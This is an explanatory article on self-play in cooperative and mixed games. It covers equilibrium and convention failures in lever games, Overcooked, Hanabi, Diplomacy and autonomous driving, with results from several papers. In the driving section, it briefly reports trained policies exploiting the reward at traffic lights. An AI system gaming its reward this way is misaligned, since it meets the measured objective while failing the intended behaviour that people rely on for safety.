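Two players each pull a left or right lever without seeing the other's choice. Both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the partner pulls left with probability q, pulling left earns q on average and pulling right earns 1 − q, so each update moves a policy towards the lever its partner pulls more often. In latest-only self-play, the partner is a copy of the current policy, so a policy that starts at 51% left ends at 100% left, and one that starts at 49% left ends at 100% right.

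Suppose run A ends on left and run B on right. The table shows what each combination of players earns.

| | Partner from run A | Partner from run B |
|---|---|---|
| Player from run A | 1 | 0 |
| Player from run B | 0 | 1 |

Each pair scores perfectly when its members play together and always fails when they play with members of the other pair. Researchers call games between separately trained policies cross-play. Over many runs that split evenly between the levers, the average cross-play score is about 0.5, the same as pulling levers at random. The problem isn't visible during training, because the score rises smoothly to its maximum. An opponent pool doesn't help, since all the later checkpoints in a run pull the same lever.

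*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* used a regret-minimising method to train 30 runs on Tiny Hanabi, a small signalling game, each from a different random starting point. The runs learned different conventions, and agents from different runs miscoordinated when they played together.

Garrido-Merchán traces the problem to treating a game with a shared reward as a single MDP over everyone's joint actions. This works for a planner that controls all the players. For separate agents, it preserves the best achievable score but not the information about which of several best joint actions each agent will pick.

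Self-play can also settle on the worse of two equilibria. Suppose two players each pull one of two levers. The left lever gives each player a reward of 4 if both pull it, but 0 to a player who pulls it alone. The right lever always gives 3. Pulling left is better only if the partner does so more than three quarters of the time. Policies that start by choosing at random therefore drift to the right lever, and each player gets 3 instead of 4.

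### Cooking with people

In a contest, an opponent's mistake helps the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent plans for the worst case and expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its human opponent errs. In a cooperative version, the agent expects its partner to help it reach 8 points, but the partner errs and both get 1.

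Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it for 20 points. They trained agents by self-play and by population-based training, which trains a group of agents together and replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. Another agent trained with a model of a human partner, which had learned to imitate recorded games between people. They had only about 16 such games for each of the five kitchens. Part of the recordings trained a separate imitation model, the "proxy human", which served as the test partner.

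The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the proxy human they struggled to match an agent that imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better than either. A planning program designed for a partner that would follow the best joint plan had a similar drop in performance, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause.

Sixty people then played with the agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two agents, leading in three kitchens and finishing about level in the other two. The gap was smaller than with the proxy human, perhaps because people learned to work around an agent's habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents relied on traffic flowing in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another, the agents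 used only the top pot and waited for its soup while the person filled the bottom one.

The human model may have helped only by showing the agent more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely because population-based training had not helped, but suggested testing it by training a single agent on many kitchens.

### Hanabi and the tenth lever

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for policies that would work with strangers without any human data. "Zero-shot" means that the partners have not practised together. In their first example, two players each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play learns to choose one of the nine, but two strangers cannot tell which one the other will pick, so they match one time in nine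 and average 0.11. They would do much better by both choosing the tenth lever.

Other-Play finds this lever by choosing the policy that maximises

E over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

Here J is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers, so a partner whose policy is to always pull the third could end up pulling any of the nine. No relabelling moves the 0.9 lever, because it has no equivalent. With the two equal levers of the earlier example, Other-Play can't achieve an expected score above 0.5, because there is no distinct lever to agree on.

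Hanabi is a much larger test. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and together they build a stack of cards numbered 1 to 5 in each of five colours, for a maximum of 25 points. Three misplayed cards end the game. A player can use a turn to give a hint, which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Because hints are scarce, good partners give them extra meanings, such as "play your newest card".

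The colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player in every training game. This stops players from using a private code in which a red hint means one thing and a blue hint another. Hu and colleagues trained 12 networks with each method and tested every pair over 10,000 games. Some networks also had the auxiliary task of predicting whether each of their own cards could be played or discarded.

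| Training | Score with its training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with auxiliary task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods score about equally well in self-play. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a hint that meant "discard your first card" and its partner took it to mean "play your second". The auxiliary task alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from relying on the literal meaning of hints.

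Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. On the same decks, Other-Play scored higher in 15 of the 20 comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee good play with people.

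Shuffling the colours removes only conventions that depend on particular colours. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. Off-belief learning, a later method, addresses this more directly. It first trains an agent to read past actions only for their literal content, then lets later levels of training infer more, as *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) explains. Hu and colleagues had tried another layered method, k-level reasoning, without success. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) revisits that method and describes Other-Play's zero-shot score as the previous best.

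### Training with varied partners

Another remedy is to train with partners who have different habits. Suppose two players each choose one of the two equal levers ten times in a row, and the partner always pulls the same one. An agent trained only with left-pullers learns to pull left and scores 0 with a right-puller. If half of its training partners pull left and half pull right, it does best by guessing in the first round and then copying the partner, which earns 9.5 out of 10 on average. The agent needs a memory and enough rounds to use it. Copying can fail if both players do it, because two copiers who start on different levers keep swapping and never match.

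Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) first trains a pool of self-play agents separately, so that they learn different conventions, and then trains a new agent to cooperate with the frozen pool. The method resembles fictitious play, but its partners come from many training runs instead of one run's history.

The pool still contains only partners who try to maximise the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Every agent in the pool makes onion soup, so when a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the FCP agent spoils it. The pool therefore also needs partners whose preferences the game's reward does not favour.

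Separate training runs may find similar conventions by chance. CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), instead trains each new convention to work badly with the earlier ones, then trains an agent to handle them all. In a study with people in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, it was the only method to beat 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.045). In the same study, the self-play convention fitted only half of the situations in which conventions mattered.

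Recent work has taken up Carroll and colleagues' suggestion of using many kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied environments in a method called CECP. In the five original kitchens, CECP outperformed FCP, CoMeDi and a method that varied only the environment, both in cross-play and with models of human players. In addition, 73 people played a 200-step game with each method in two of the kitchens. The study suggests that neither kind of variety is enough alone.

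Researchers are now testing language models for the same weakness. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a version of Tiny Hanabi with two equally good conventions and a safe fallback that corresponds to the 0.9 lever.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy combines cooperation and competition. Seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18. All players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. A unit usually needs support from another to take a defended region, so players need temporary allies. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk.

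In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human games. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions per turn, so DORA's network proposes a small set of them. DORA computes an approximate equilibrium among these, adds any better responses it finds, and trains its networks on the result.

In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it first. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its average over both sides was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. Even in this two-player game it was far from equilibrium, since an agent trained to exploit it won about 90% of games.

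The result was different in the seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another, so an agent as strong as the others should score about 14.3%. DipNet, from *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019), is a network trained on more than 150,000 human games. SearchBot adds search to networks trained on human play.

| One agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs |
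|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Self-play starting from human games | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA scored slightly below an equal share among SearchBots, but a lone SearchBot scored far lower among DORAs. This suggests that DORA plays well within its own conventions and that these differ from human ones. The best evidence comes from a second DORA, trained the same way from a different random start. One copy of the first scored 7.5% among six of the second, and one copy of the second scored 3.2% among six of the first. A difference in strength cannot explain why both scored below an equal share, which is 14.3% with seven players.

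The rules of support explain how this can happen. When two allies attack a region together, one must move in while the other orders support for exactly that move. Either ally can be the attacker, and either arrangement is stable once everyone expects it. If both players order support, nobody moves, and if both move, neither has support. A lone outsider makes such mistakes while the other six players coordinate.

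Self-play can still work with more than two players, even without a guarantee. Bakhtin and colleagues note that similar methods produced very strong play in six-player poker. In Diplomacy, starting from networks trained on human games was enough to make self-play useful among human-like players. Bakhtin and colleagues got their best results by keeping the network that proposes actions fixed at its human-trained version and stopping training early.

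Later work adds a penalty for moving away from a policy that imitates people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that search with this penalty predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much better. The penalty has the same form as the magnet term in magnetic mirror descent, but here the imitation policy also determines which equilibrium the agent approaches.

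### Driving without human data

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy entirely by self-play that beat the best specialised programs on three benchmarks, although driving seems to need conventions even more than Diplomacy does. Hu and colleagues used the choice between driving on the left and on the right to explain the problem they studied.

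One network controlled up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world, and each road user received its own observations and reward. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, took under ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors, and did not include the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best earlier program | Self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, simulated roads with scripted hazards | 88.3 | 94.7 |
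| nuPlan, scenes from real traffic | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax, scenes from Waymo's recordings | 94.3 | 99.2 |

This is the strongest evidence that self-play without human data can produce useful behaviour outside two-player contests, although several features of the test made conventions matter less.

The other cars did not drive quite like people. In nuPlan and Waymax, a scene starts from a real recording, but a simple rule then sets each car's speed to keep a safe gap from the car ahead. The cars in CARLA also follow rules. The policy does not have to understand a signal or take its expected turn to drive among any of these cars.

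The training also supplied many conventions directly. The policy receives the direction of every lane as input, and its reward includes terms for following that direction, staying near the centre of the lane and not crossing a stop line at a red light. The map therefore determines which side to drive on, so the policy does not have to choose between two equally good options.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also varied the training partners by randomising the weights on each road user's reward terms, so some drove cautiously, some ran red lights and a few drove against the traffic. Up to 5% of road users sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. The policy could not see another driver's settings, so it had to learn to be safe around all of them. The aim was a defensive driver that does not depend on others' cooperation. Slowing down often resembles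 the 0.9 lever, since it takes a little longer but usually works whatever the other driver does.

Later studies support parts of this explanation. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar policies that fell short of the original on CARLA and Waymax. They traced the gap to specific failures, such as policies exploiting the reward at traffic lights and having no incentive to stop at stop signs.

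*DriveZero* (2026) compared training one car among simulated traffic with self-play in which the same policy also drove up to ten other cars. Self-play showed no consistent advantage across six evaluations, although it trained for twice as many updates. Performance on these evaluations may therefore depend more on careful driving than on interaction with other learners. Self-play also provides practice in recovering from mistakes. In an example from *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a self-play policy that started near the edge of the road steered back to its lane, while a policy trained to imitate experts drifted off. Expert recordings rarely contain such situations.

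### Thirty minutes of human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) removed most of the hand-designed reward. Their drivers earned 1 for reaching a destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. This reward does not rule out driving in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

They first trained a small network to imitate a limited amount of human driving, then froze it and added a penalty to self-play:

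loss = PPO loss + λ · KL(human model, policy)

The constant λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls the policy towards the human model in the situations that the policy reaches. In the main test, the policy drove one car in 10,000 recorded scenes while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The table gives the share of scenes with a collision that was the policy's fault.

| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions |
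|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation with further tuning | 52 days | 1.6% |

Collisions were also milder with the penalty. About 50 of the 213 at-fault collisions under plain self-play exceeded 15 miles per hour, compared with about one of 62 with the penalty. Plain self-play produced drivers that rushed and squeezed through narrow gaps, finishing in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 with the penalty.

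Cornelisse and colleagues also trained agents against the recorded traffic. These agents had even fewer at-fault collisions in that traffic (0.2–0.3%), but when copies of the policy drove every car, they did worse than agents trained by self-play with 30 minutes of human data (0.8–1.2% versus 0.2%).

*SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses a large model of human driving as the reference, which provides a reward for human-like behaviour during self-play. Cornelisse and colleagues' results suggest that a much smaller reference can be enough to avoid collisions, though their policies scored lower on realism than the imitation method.

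The recorded drivers could not react to the policy, so the main test measures whether the policy fits human habits but not whether people could adapt to it. In 200 scenes that Cornelisse and colleagues chose for their difficult interactions, the at-fault collision rate of the policies trained with human data rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. In some of these scenes, a recorded car cut in so abruptly that almost no response could have prevented a collision.
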